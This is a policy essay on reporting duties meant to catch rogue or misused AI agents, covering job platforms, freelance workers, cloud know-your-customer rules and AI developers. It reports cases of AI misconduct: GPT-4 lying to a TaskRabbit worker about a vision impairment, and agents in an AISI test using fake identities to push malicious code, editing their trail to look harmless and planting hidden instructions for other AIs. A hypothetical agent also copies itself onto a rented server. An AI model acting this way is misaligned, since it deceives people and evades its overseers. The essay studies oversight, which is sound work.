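A platform could avoid screening most harmless tasks if agents could prove who they act for and what they may do. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities and better management of agents may solve many of the banks' problems with rogue agents. Meta is working on a signal called Poppy that would show companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

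*Infrastructure for AI Agents* divides identification into verifying a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. Banks already verify their customers, but many other services have only pseudonymous accounts, and labels attached to an agent's output can be removed. Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry that would give each agent an identifier, like a car's number plate. A platform could check only that the identifier exists or, for a riskier task, ask the registry what the agent may do and who gave permission.

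The table uses the same million tasks and 0.4 percent false-positive rate. It assumes that the platform screens only tasks without verified permission, and that none of the 10 unauthorised agents can show such permission.

| Harmless tasks with verified permission | Harmless tasks left to screen | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 9 | 0.2% |
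| 90% | 100,000 | 400 | 9 | 2% |
| 98% | 20,000 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

If 98 percent of harmless tasks carried verified permission, one in ten of the platform's flags would be correct, even with a screen no better than the RentAHuman rules. The platform could not reach that rate by checking agents alone, because tasks that people post by hand carry no agent identifier, and these were about two-thirds of all tasks on RentAHuman. People would have to verify themselves too, and Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that proving one is not an AI agent is a burden.

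The assumption about unauthorised agents is the weakest part of the calculation. An agent that has slipped its owner's control may still carry the owner's genuine identifier, just as an employee who steals from a firm still has a staff pass. Only the description of what the agent is permitted to do could expose it, and a loose description, as in the convention beer case, might not. If half the unauthorised agents passed the check, only about one flag in nineteen would be correct at 98 percent coverage. Copies raise a similar difficulty, because one agent can become a thousand identical ones in moments, and a registry would have to track which of them the permission covers.

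Identity registration would do little to detect criminals who use agents, since they can register in their own names or through a company and give the agent full permission to commit the crime. It would help investigators afterwards, because they could ask the registry who was behind the order. An AI system with no owner could not register honestly, so its tasks would fall into the small group that the platform still screens.

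### Combining the triggers

The evidence supports having platforms report tasks that involve any of a short list of serious harms, whoever orders them. The form should record how the order arrived and whether the platform had verified who placed it. Analysts could then find out how often AI agents are involved without the law treating an agent's involvement as suspicious.

When a task looks harmless but shows signs of automation, the platform should ask the owner whether the order is theirs, and report the task only if the owner denies it or cannot be reached. In the million-task example, the platform would question about 4,000 owners who had done nothing wrong. If 98 percent of them confirmed the order, the platform would report the other 80 along with the 9 real cases, so about one report in ten would again be real. Software could send the questions for almost nothing, and an owner who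 had lost control of an agent would learn of it at once.

The question must reach the owner by a route the agent doesn't control, because an agent that can read its owner's email can also answer a question sent there. The platform shouldn't ask about tasks on the list of serious harms, since that would warn a criminal. An owner's yes is also weak proof that the owner is paying attention, because people who receive many such questions tend to approve them without reading. The platform would therefore have to ask few questions and name the task, the place and the price in each one.

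## Reports from job platforms and the people who do the work

A job platform can check an odd order with the account's owner, but the person who accepts the job usually has to rely on what the client says. Platforms and workers therefore notice different things, and they have different reasons not to report them.

### What a platform can see

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman, describes how an AI agent could spy on someone through harmless-looking errands. In its example, a client tells the agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine, and the agent splits the job among three workers who don't know about each other. One confirms what time the person leaves a certain building each morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and the third notes which car is parked outside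 another address at night.

If one account posted all three errands, the platform has records of them together, along with the messages, posting times and payment details. RentAHuman takes payment through ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST, so a shared card might connect the errands even if the agent had opened three accounts.

Screening each errand separately would not catch this plan, because none of the three would be on a list of serious harms. A search for repeated addresses would fail too, since each errand names a different one. The platform would have to look for payers who make several requests to watch private addresses, and accept some false alarms about estate agents and private investigators. Banks do something similar when they add up related transactions to see whether they reach $5,000.

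Platforms can already remove posts and ban accounts without a new law, and RentAHuman screens the people who sign up. When JURIST's commentator registered from Iran, the company told him that its paid tasks were not available in his country. He argues that such filters block far more people than sanctions law requires. A reporting duty with heavy fines could have the same effect if platforms found it cheaper to turn away whole countries than to examine tasks. Reports should therefore be based on what a task involves and who is paying for it, never on nationality alone.

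A ban protects only the platform that imposes it, because the poster can go to another site. Deleting the post may also destroy the evidence. A legal duty would require the platform to keep a copy before removing anything, send the details to a body that can compare them with reports from other sites, and warn any worker still on the job.

JURIST's commentator also asks who is responsible when an agent writes a criminal instruction that its owner never saw and could not have predicted. Courts may take years to answer, but platforms could start reporting before then, just as banks report suspicious activity without proof of a crime.

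### A duty that companies underused

Neither SAFE nor the proposed registry of agents would put such a duty on job platforms, but American law puts a similar one on the companies that supply pharmacies with opioids and other controlled drugs. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b) (reproduced by FindLaw), requires distributors to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when they find one. Orders count as suspicious if they are unusually large or frequent, or if they depart substantially from the normal pattern. DEA guidance from January 2023 confirmed that the law sets no numerical limits, so each company decides whether to use limits and where to set them.

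This duty goes further than a bank's, because a bank can report a customer and keep serving him. A distributor that reports an order must either refuse to ship it or investigate and conclude that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the law this way in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), a lawsuit over the opioid epidemic.

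The three companies in the case, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, distribute about 90 percent of the opioids sold in the United States. Each set a monthly limit for every pharmacy and held any order that reached it. Staff then decided whether the order was suspicious, and they reported very few. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the limit for one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them. In Colorado, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from 2008 to 2013 and also reported 16, all connected to one recently dropped customer, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. McKesson paid the $150 million in 2017 to settle the government's allegations, after paying $13.25 million over similar ones in 2008.

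AmerisourceBergen reported about 2 percent of the flagged orders from that pharmacy, but a low rate is not damning in itself, since large American banks file on only about 4 percent of their alerts. The distributors' repeated increases to pharmacies' limits are stronger evidence against them. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were its main business, and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying them. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that were close to their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones before the company had to report them. Some McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic".

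Even a limit that nobody raises by hand can drift upwards. AmerisourceBergen set each pharmacy's limit at three times its average monthly orders over the previous four months. If a job platform used the same formula and recalculated the limit every month, a poster who had been ordering 10 tasks a month could order almost 30 the next month, then 45, 71 and 117, without being flagged. Cardinal multiplied the average for pharmacies of a similar size by four, which would slow this increase. A platform could also use Cardinal's method for new accounts with no history, but it would flag honest customers whose business was unusually large.

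The distributors had a serious defence. They had shown their systems to the DEA, which did not object to the design, and the trial judge found that they had blocked every order they identified as suspicious. Doctors who prescribed opioids in good faith were also a major cause of the rise in supply. The judge ruled for the distributors, holding that they only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market. In October 2025 the appeals court rejected that reading. It held that the duty covers each order, because much of the harm is done by the time a pharmacy has gone that far. It sent the case back without deciding whether the distributors had broken the law.

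The government also made poor use of the reports it received. The Justice Department's inspector general, DOJ OIG, found that the DEA's database contained reports from only 8 of about 1,400 companies that had to send them. Salon's *Chilling report reveals how the DEA inflamed the opioid crisis* (2019) explains that those eight had agreements to report centrally, while most of the other reports went to DEA field offices that never uploaded them. Some offices kept them in paper folders, according to GAO's *Suspicious Order Reporting*, and investigators had to search each office or system separately. The DEA opened a central online database in October 2019 and requires companies that use it to give a reason for their suspicion. A report there now satisfies the legal duty to report, according to DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*.

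Banks are accused of reporting too much and drug distributors of reporting too little. This is probably largely because a bank that files a report keeps the customer, while a distributor that calls an order suspicious has to hold up the sale. A job platform that takes a share of each payment would be in the distributor's position if it had to cancel every task it reported. Letting the platform report a doubtful task and carry on would remove much of its incentive to overlook suspicious tasks, though some harmful tasks would then go ahead. Holding a task for a few hours while the owner confirms it would cost the platform less than cancelling it. Tasks on the list of serious harms should stop in any case.

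A platform could make both mistakes at once, reporting small customers freely to look diligent while raising the limits for its biggest ones. To prevent this, a law could require platforms to log every change to a limit, with the reason and the name of the employee who approved it. In the opioid case, lawyers had to piece together the history of limit changes from company emails and testimony years later.

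### What a worker can see

A freelancer sees the task and the messages, and may also see things the platform has no record of, such as who answered the door or how heavy the package was. But the freelancer usually can't tell whether the client is a person, even by asking.

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. In one test, the model hired a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that it could not solve the puzzles and should use a paid service, 2Captcha, whose sign-up page required solving one. The Alignment Research Center published the prompt along with the model's exchange with the worker.

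The first job was to open a 2Captcha account and send back the login, and a worker did this without asking whether the client was a robot. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critic's reading of the documents by thinkingaides, reports this and adds that the researchers gave the model a debit card with $250 on it. In a later exchange, the worker asked, with a laughing symbol, whether the client was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, according to Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023). It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, in a reply that Gizmodo quotes, and the worker supplied the solution.

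The researchers chose the task and paid for it, so the case is weak evidence of what an agent would do on its own. It is better evidence of how little a worker can find out. The worker's suspicion was correct, but the answer was plausible, since a person with poor eyesight might well need such a service, and the worker had no way to check it. TaskRabbit could have looked at the account's activity.

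The first job was the more suspicious one, although it raised no question. Opening an account for a stranger and handing over the password is the kind of work that the RentAHuman study classed as account fraud, and two of its simple screening rules would probably have flagged it. A worker's report and a platform's filter would therefore catch different things. The worker's report would be most useful if it included the client's answer, so that the platform could compare it with its own records.

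### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's model Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs that included the model.

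In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

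AISI found no evidence of real harm and cautions that the test conditions helped to produce the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI is describing its own mistake and, according to Scientific American, declined interview requests, but it has said that it will work with the research group METR on an independent review. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper that Willison quotes. That uncertainty affects how to judge the model, but it does not change the pressure that the maintainer faced.

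The maintainer could read the code and had the authority to reject it without losing a fee. A TaskRabbit worker hired to photograph buildings for $25 usually has no comparable expertise or authority, and loses the fee by refusing the job.

AISI learned of the activity on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The agent was still running when somebody challenged its code, so an outsider may well have had doubts before AISI did. That person could not have alerted AISI, because the fake identities did not show who was running the agent. GitHub, the site that hosted the project, could act against the accounts without knowing their owner. After AISI told GitHub what had happened, they worked together to remove what the agent had left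 behind and notify the users it had contacted. A report from the maintainer to GitHub might have started that work sooner.

The agent's response to the public challenge also suggests that workers who suspect a client should save the messages before questioning the client, because an agent can rewrite its side of the conversation in seconds. Platforms could help by keeping the original version of every edited post and message.

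### A legal duty or a tip line for workers

A freelancer can risk more than a platform by reporting a client. On RentAHuman, workers are paid on completion, so one who stops halfway may lose the fee. On sites where clients rate workers, the client may leave a bad rating, which can mean fewer jobs later. A worker who has already delivered a package may fear that reporting it amounts to a confession.

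A legal duty to report might help some workers, since they could tell an angry client that they had no choice. It would also cover people who notice something wrong but would rather not get involved. But a prosecutor would have to show what a worker understood from a single odd job, and one country's law could not reach workers everywhere. The test for banks, "reason to suspect", is fair for trained staff who can see a customer's history, but it would be harsh on a courier. A duty could even reduce reporting, because a worker who realised the truth a week late would already have broken the law and so have a new reason to stay silent.

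A voluntary tip line avoids these problems but would probably get fewer tips, some of them from people with a grudge. If workers had to give the task number, the platform could check that the task existed and that the worker had accepted it. Workers could send tips through the platform's app, and the platform would have to review each one and pass on those that met the legal test. Workers would also need a line outside the platform, because the platform earns money from the client. Platforms should log every tip so that an inspector could compare the tips with the reports the platform filed, as the court compared 775 orders with 16.

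Workers would also need a safe harbour like the one for banks, along with other protections. The platform could quietly discard any rating from a client whom the worker had reported. The law could bar prosecutors from using a report against the worker who filed it, if the worker had reported promptly and had not understood the job. It should not protect someone who knew what the job was for, because accomplices could then file reports to shield themselves.

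Keeping the worker's name secret would be harder than it is at a bank. Lind, the receptionist in the invented bank case, could not easily tell which teller or computer had raised the alarm. A client who hired one person to collect one package would know whom to blame if the platform closed the account that evening. When nobody is in immediate danger, the platform could protect the worker by waiting and acting as part of a wider review of accounts.

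Paying a reward for each tip would encourage people to invent tips, for instance by posting a job from one account and reporting it from another. It would be safer to pay workers only the fee they lost by reporting, out of money the client paid in advance. Someone who reported his own job would then get back only his own money. If the job turned out to be innocent, the platform should refund the client and pay the worker's fee itself, with a cap on how often one worker can claim.

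Replacing the fees of workers who send in tips need not be expensive. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, if one tip in ten were useful, each useful tip would cost $250 in replaced fees. Reviewing ten tips would take more than three hours at FinCEN's 20 minutes a case.

### Reports by agents

An AI agent may also notice what another agent is doing, for example when it receives a suspicious order or finds instructions another agent has left online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* includes incident reporting among the systems society will need as agents spread, and proposes that agents dealing with other agents should be able to file reports, as people can. It also describes rollbacks, which cancel or undo an agent's actions. A platform could combine the two by pausing an account's other open tasks while it checks a report about one of them.

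Agents have some advantages as witnesses because they don't worry about a bad rating and can file a report within seconds, while the other agent is still working. But an agent usually follows its owner's instructions, and an owner may not want it to report a paying customer. Agents could also file reports so easily that they overwhelm whoever has to read them.

The AISI tests give another reason for caution. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them, which shows that an agent can see another's misconduct and treat it as help. But those agents had the same task and nobody had asked them to report anything, so the case doesn't show how a courier company's agent would behave if its owner had told it to report.

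An agent in the same tests also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. Someone could use this technique to make honest agents file false reports about a competitor, or to stop them from reporting at all. A thousand matching reports might then come from a single planted sentence, and analysts could mistake them for independent reports. An agent's report should therefore include the exact text that prompted it, and the company or person that runs the agent should be answerable for the report. Until someone has checked the text, it would be safer to treat the report as a reason to review the account than as a reason to close it.

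## Reports from cloud providers and AI developers

An AI agent needs a computer to run on and a model to decide what it does next, and companies often supply both. A cloud provider rents out servers, storage and network connections. An AI developer runs the model and sends back its answers. Some companies do both, but the two businesses keep different records.

Suppose a small design firm has an agent that buys stock photographs and orders prints. Without instructions, the agent uses the firm's payment card to rent a server from a provider the firm has never used. It copies its own software to the server and starts sending requests to the AI developer from the new address. The provider and the developer each have part of the evidence that something has gone wrong.

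### What a cloud provider can see

The provider knows who is paying, but often little else about them. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what providers collect before opening an account, commenters said practice varied but an email address and a payment method were normal, according to the department's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In the example, the card belongs to a real firm, so the account looks ordinary.

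The provider also measures use, because it bills by the hour and the type of chip. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could probably use billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large AI model or only running one, and how much computing the work has taken. A provider can also record the internet addresses a customer connects from and how much data moves in and out.

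A cloud provider usually doesn't see the content of its customers' work. Confidentiality clauses stop providers from looking, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A provider can ask what a server is for, as a bank can ask about a payment, but Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, concede that the answer is hard to verify. The design firm's provider would see a new customer with a valid card running one small server day and night, as it would if the customer were hosting a modest website.

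### Know-your-customer checks for computing

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government borrow the banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is before or while a firm serves them. Their scheme would apply to companies that rent out enough computing to train the most advanced models:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total calculations, at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time. They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.
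2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and gets a warning at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reaches it without passing the checks loses access.
3. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and an outline of what it wants the computing for. The provider checks the identity details against official registries.
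4. The provider keeps records, watches for changes in use, and reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. Possible signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than leading models need.

The fourth step requires less judgement than a SAR because the government decides in advance what looks risky. This makes reporting easier for a provider that can't see its customers' work, but it also means that nobody reports a danger the government didn't think of.

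Egan and Heim note that compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act was poor until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. They therefore want regulators to be willing to punish deliberate failures to comply. But the increase doesn't show that the extra reports were useful.

The other warning is about structuring, since a customer could split a large project among several providers to stay under the threshold, just as Marta Lind split her cash among branches. To notice this, providers would have to compare customers, which competition law may restrict. One remedy is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

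Heim and colleagues widened the idea in 2024 by proposing four jobs for providers: securing AI systems against theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They treat reporting to the authorities as related but separate. Keeping records and cutting off access would matter most if an AI agent escaped. Records can link a server to a real person after an incident, and Heim and colleagues include an AI system that behaves like a computer worm among their examples of what a provider might shut down.

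### What American rules require

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 is based on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, was a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. The second, from October 2023, added the training of AI models.

American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to report to the Commerce Department when they know of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would send their reports to the American provider, which would pass them on and stop supplying any reseller that refused to report. According to Allison and Triolo, a report would cover the expected amount of computing, the start and finish dates, the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches, and the provider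 would have to get much of this from the customer.

A report under this rule would resemble a currency transaction report more than a SAR, because technical conditions would trigger it, not suspicion of the customer. A foreign university training a model that met those conditions would trigger the same report as a hostile government.

The proposed identity checks are much broader, because they would cover foreign customers' accounts of any size unless Commerce granted an exemption. According to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the definition of infrastructure also includes services that speed up websites or relay traffic, and violations would carry civil and criminal penalties. Commerce could also order providers to restrict or close the accounts of foreign customers it linked to hacking.

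None of this is in force. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn it. The 2023 order on which the AI part was based has also been revoked, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use.

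Commerce has since turned to export controls instead. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 18 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

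Under this rule, suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a foreign data centre won't or can't give enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier therefore can't protect itself by avoiding an answer. WilmerHale also questions the rule's legal basis. Commerce had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to change this, which Congress has not passed.

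| Scheme | Status | What triggers action | Effect on an agent that rents one ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Proposal by researchers | Computing on the scale of GPT-4's training, then a match with a high-risk profile | None |
| Commerce rule of January 2024 | Proposed, not in force | A foreign customer trains a large model | An identity check if the account is foreign, but no report |
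| Commerce rule of November 2026 | In force, open for comment | Data centres offer restricted companies the power of about 750 top chips | None |

The law firms' summaries of the 2026 rule describe licences, questions to customers and some reports on chip shipments, but no duty to report a customer who seems suspicious.

### Whether a provider would notice a small agent

If the design firm's agent rents a server for $2 an hour, it spends $17,520 a year and would take about 2,850 years to reach Egan and Heim's $50 million threshold. Even an agent that rented eight of the most advanced chips would use about 1 percent of the power that triggers the 2026 rule.

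Egan and Heim deliberately chose a high threshold, expecting a few customers to use enormous amounts of computing and many to come nowhere near the limit. Their scheme excludes the computing needed to run finished models. In a footnote, they write that an AI system might act like a worm and try to acquire more computing, so checks should ensure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But the full checks start only near the threshold, so an agent using little computing would never face them. They also suggest lighter checks for all cloud customers, using the 2021 order.

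Lighter checks would stop an agent that tried to open an account in its own name, since it has no company registration or passport. These checks wouldn't stop the design firm's agent, which uses the firm's name and card. They would confirm that the firm exists but wouldn't reveal that it hadn't placed the order. Asking the owner would work better if the question went through somebody who already knew the firm, such as the card issuer.

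A provider could also look for unusual patterns of use. In *Position*, a paper on governing AI beyond the model itself, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) think this could work for misuse that needs a lot of computing, such as searching code for security flaws. But they doubt that such misuse will stand out for long among legitimate heavy users. An agent that writes messages to couriers needs very little computing, so it would stand out even less.

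They find the techniques more promising in combination. If an automated filter flagged dangerous content and the same account's computing use jumped, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known purpose of a verified customer. The provider can filter content when it runs the model for the customer, but a customer who rents bare hardware and installs a model on it keeps the content private.

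Laws that single out powerful models have the same gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Ansari notes that neither this threshold nor the one in the revoked American order covers the model's use after training. More computing at the time of use can partly make up for less training. In his illustration, a model trained with a hundredth of the usual calculations matches a larger one by making repeated attempts at each problem or reasoning for longer.

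Checking customers is also harder when models are in use than when they are being trained. Training a large model involves a big contract, while requests to use one arrive in great numbers, often from other programs. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI in use. He found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven of them. An agent that escapes from a cooperating company would be one of the easier cases, as long as it keeps using that company's model.

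### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, objected to the 2024 proposal in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. Providers would have to ask every customer to find out which ones are foreign, so Americans would need to prove their status too. Providers would store foreign customers' card numbers and the time and IP address of every visit. They would then have to give the government subscriber details, which CDT believes the Stored Communications Act forbids without a subpoena or other legal process.

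Egan and Heim answer that a provider can run their scheme with billing data and the ownership records that companies already give their banks, without opening any customer's files. This addresses the fear that providers will read their customers' work, but not CDT's main complaint, which is about giving the identity records themselves to the state. A statute protects banks that do this, and cloud providers would need one as well.

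The 2021 commenters generally supported checking identities, but most worried about the cost, and some thought skilled hackers would get past any check. Commerce accepted that the rule would be expensive for some providers and tried to adapt the duties to each company's size and risks. Egan and Heim expect their own scheme to cost little because it would affect only a few customers of large companies. They contrast this with banking, where complying with financial crime rules cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022, by one estimate.

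Some commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if Commerce could order accounts closed. Egan and Heim share this worry because rules in one country could push customers who value privacy towards places with fewer rules. They want the United States to bring allies into a common scheme, threatening to withhold American chips if necessary. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, while cloud companies only confirm that the developers have done so. Foreign companies' plans would then not be sent to Washington.

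These replies depend on the high threshold. A scheme that covers a handful of customers can be cheap and fairly private, and those customers can't easily go elsewhere because they need scarce chips. Each objection would be much stronger if the threshold were low enough to catch the design firm's agent, because the scheme would then cover nearly every customer of every provider, and ordinary servers are available in almost any country.

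A more sensible rule would require providers to keep account records for a fixed time and to report small customers only after a specific event, such as a cardholder denying having opened the account or a credible complaint that a server is attacking somebody. No existing proposal contains exactly this rule, and it would expose an agent only after the agent had drawn attention. But it would give investigators a name, or at least a payment card, to start from.

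Goemans and colleagues say cloud monitoring faces major legal, technical and commercial hurdles, and call for more research on whether it is feasible. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they have an interest in the answer. Their specific doubts are still reasonable, and the arithmetic for small agents supports them.

### What an AI developer can see

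The developer has a much better view of what an agent is trying to do. According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, most commercial AI systems process user input as unencrypted text. A developer can scan this text for signs of misuse, then warn the user or limit or ban the account. In the example, the requests in which the agent planned to rent a server would have passed through the developer's systems.

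In September 2025 the developer Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

Developers aren't always the first to notice an attack, however. In February 2026 researchers discovered that attackers had used OpenAI's models together with Claude to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities. Each developer could have seen only the steps that went through its own model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to spread their work across models and companies more often, until no single observer has enough data to recognise an attack.

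American law already lets developers tell the authorities some of what they see. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to users' communications but makes exceptions for consent, ordinary business needs and the protection of the company's property. A developer may also go to the police if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto points out that these provisions permit disclosure but do not clearly require it.

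The emergency exception also doesn't cover slower threats. An agent that hires people to photograph electricity substations over several months may be planning something serious, but nobody is in immediate danger. The developer could ban the account, but de Mello Barreto argues for a central reporting system because banned users can move to another company's model. A safe harbour like the one for banks would let a developer report such a case before it became an emergency.

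### The reward for not looking

De Mello Barreto considers two American precedents for such a system, the Bank Secrecy Act and 18 U.S.C. § 2258A. Under § 2258A, online service providers must report any child sexual abuse material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they have no duty to search for it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have followed a similar pattern for AI, with a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours of discovery.

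A reporting duty of this kind is less intrusive than the banks' duty, but de Mello Barreto warns that it can discourage monitoring, because a company that must report only what it finds can avoid reporting by not looking.

Developers could have a strong financial incentive not to screen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spends $50,000 a year on screening and files 200 reports at $100 each. Its staff also wrongly dismiss two flagged cases a year, and each mistake carries a 5 percent chance of a $1 million fine for failing to report a known danger. The developer's expected cost is $170,000 a year: $50,000 for screening, $20,000 for reports and $100,000 in fines. A developer that doesn't screen has no known dangers to report, so it avoids all these costs.

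Doubling the fine raises the cost of screening to $270,000 and leaves the cost of not screening at zero, so companies that have to report only what they find have more reason not to look. In Takáts's model, by contrast, the state can fine banks for laundering they failed to notice, so a larger fine at first makes them look harder.

Developers have other reasons to screen for abuse, which damages their reputation and can harm their own systems. De Mello Barreto thinks they probably already monitor users who have consented. The reporting duty might therefore have little effect on existing screening but make companies reluctant to extend it.

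His example from outside AI is Meta, which reports abuse material found on public Facebook feeds but can't detect it in WhatsApp messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them by default. Encryption reduces what Meta can report, but this doesn't show that Meta chose it to avoid reporting, since it also protects users' privacy. AI companies could end up in the same position if they move models onto users' devices or use methods, still in development, that let a model work on encrypted text.

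### What the constitution allows

American courts accepted the child-protection law partly because it doesn't require companies to search for the material they must report. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain free not to search their users' data. If a law forced AI developers to scan every conversation, a court might treat the scan as a government search.

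A different line of cases governs banks' monitoring of their customers. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, noting that the Act covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court developed the doctrine that people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected mobile phone location records even though a phone company held them. The Court considered how revealing and extensive the information was, and whether people could avoid its collection.

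A cloud provider's payment and usage records are much like the bank records in *Miller*. Conversations with an AI system can be far more intimate, and de Mello Barreto thinks the first two *Carpenter* factors weigh in favour of protecting them. He finds the third factor weaker, because people choose to type their questions. It may be stronger for AI agents, because an agent that reads its owner's email and calendar in the background sends the developer much that the owner never typed and may not know about.

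De Mello Barreto's middle course is to make developers keep certain records, as banks do, and let the government see them only through legal process. Developers would then have something to search when an investigator came with a warrant, even if they hadn't looked themselves. Blanket record-keeping could still fail under *Carpenter*, so he sketches safeguards:

- automated scanning only for set signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons;
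- a ban on sending the government conversations in bulk when nothing in them has been flagged;
- deletion after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves the data;
- a ban on using the data for lesser offences;
- independent oversight, and a right to sue for users whose data a company or official misuses.

He presents these as speculation, and the first raises a legal problem. If the scanning were compulsory, the argument that succeeded in *Rosenow* would no longer apply, and the law would have to be justified on the same grounds as the Bank Secrecy Act. A duty to screen job posts is probably legally safer, because nobody can expect privacy in a post on a public website. The fine suggested earlier for platforms that don't run a reasonable check would therefore be riskier to apply to AI developers.

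Legislators could encourage developers to screen for misuse without requiring it. They could protect developers from fines for honest mistakes about conversations they had flagged, which in the invented example would remove $100,000 of the $170,000. They could also require each developer to publish which kinds of misuse it screens for. A developer could still choose not to screen, but its customers and competitors would know.

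### Comparing what each company knows

In the design firm's case, the developer sees requests on the firm's account from an unfamiliar address, and the cloud provider knows that someone has just rented the server at that address. Neither fact is alarming by itself, since firms often change servers. Combined with the agent's messages about renting the server, they would give the developer good reason to call the firm.

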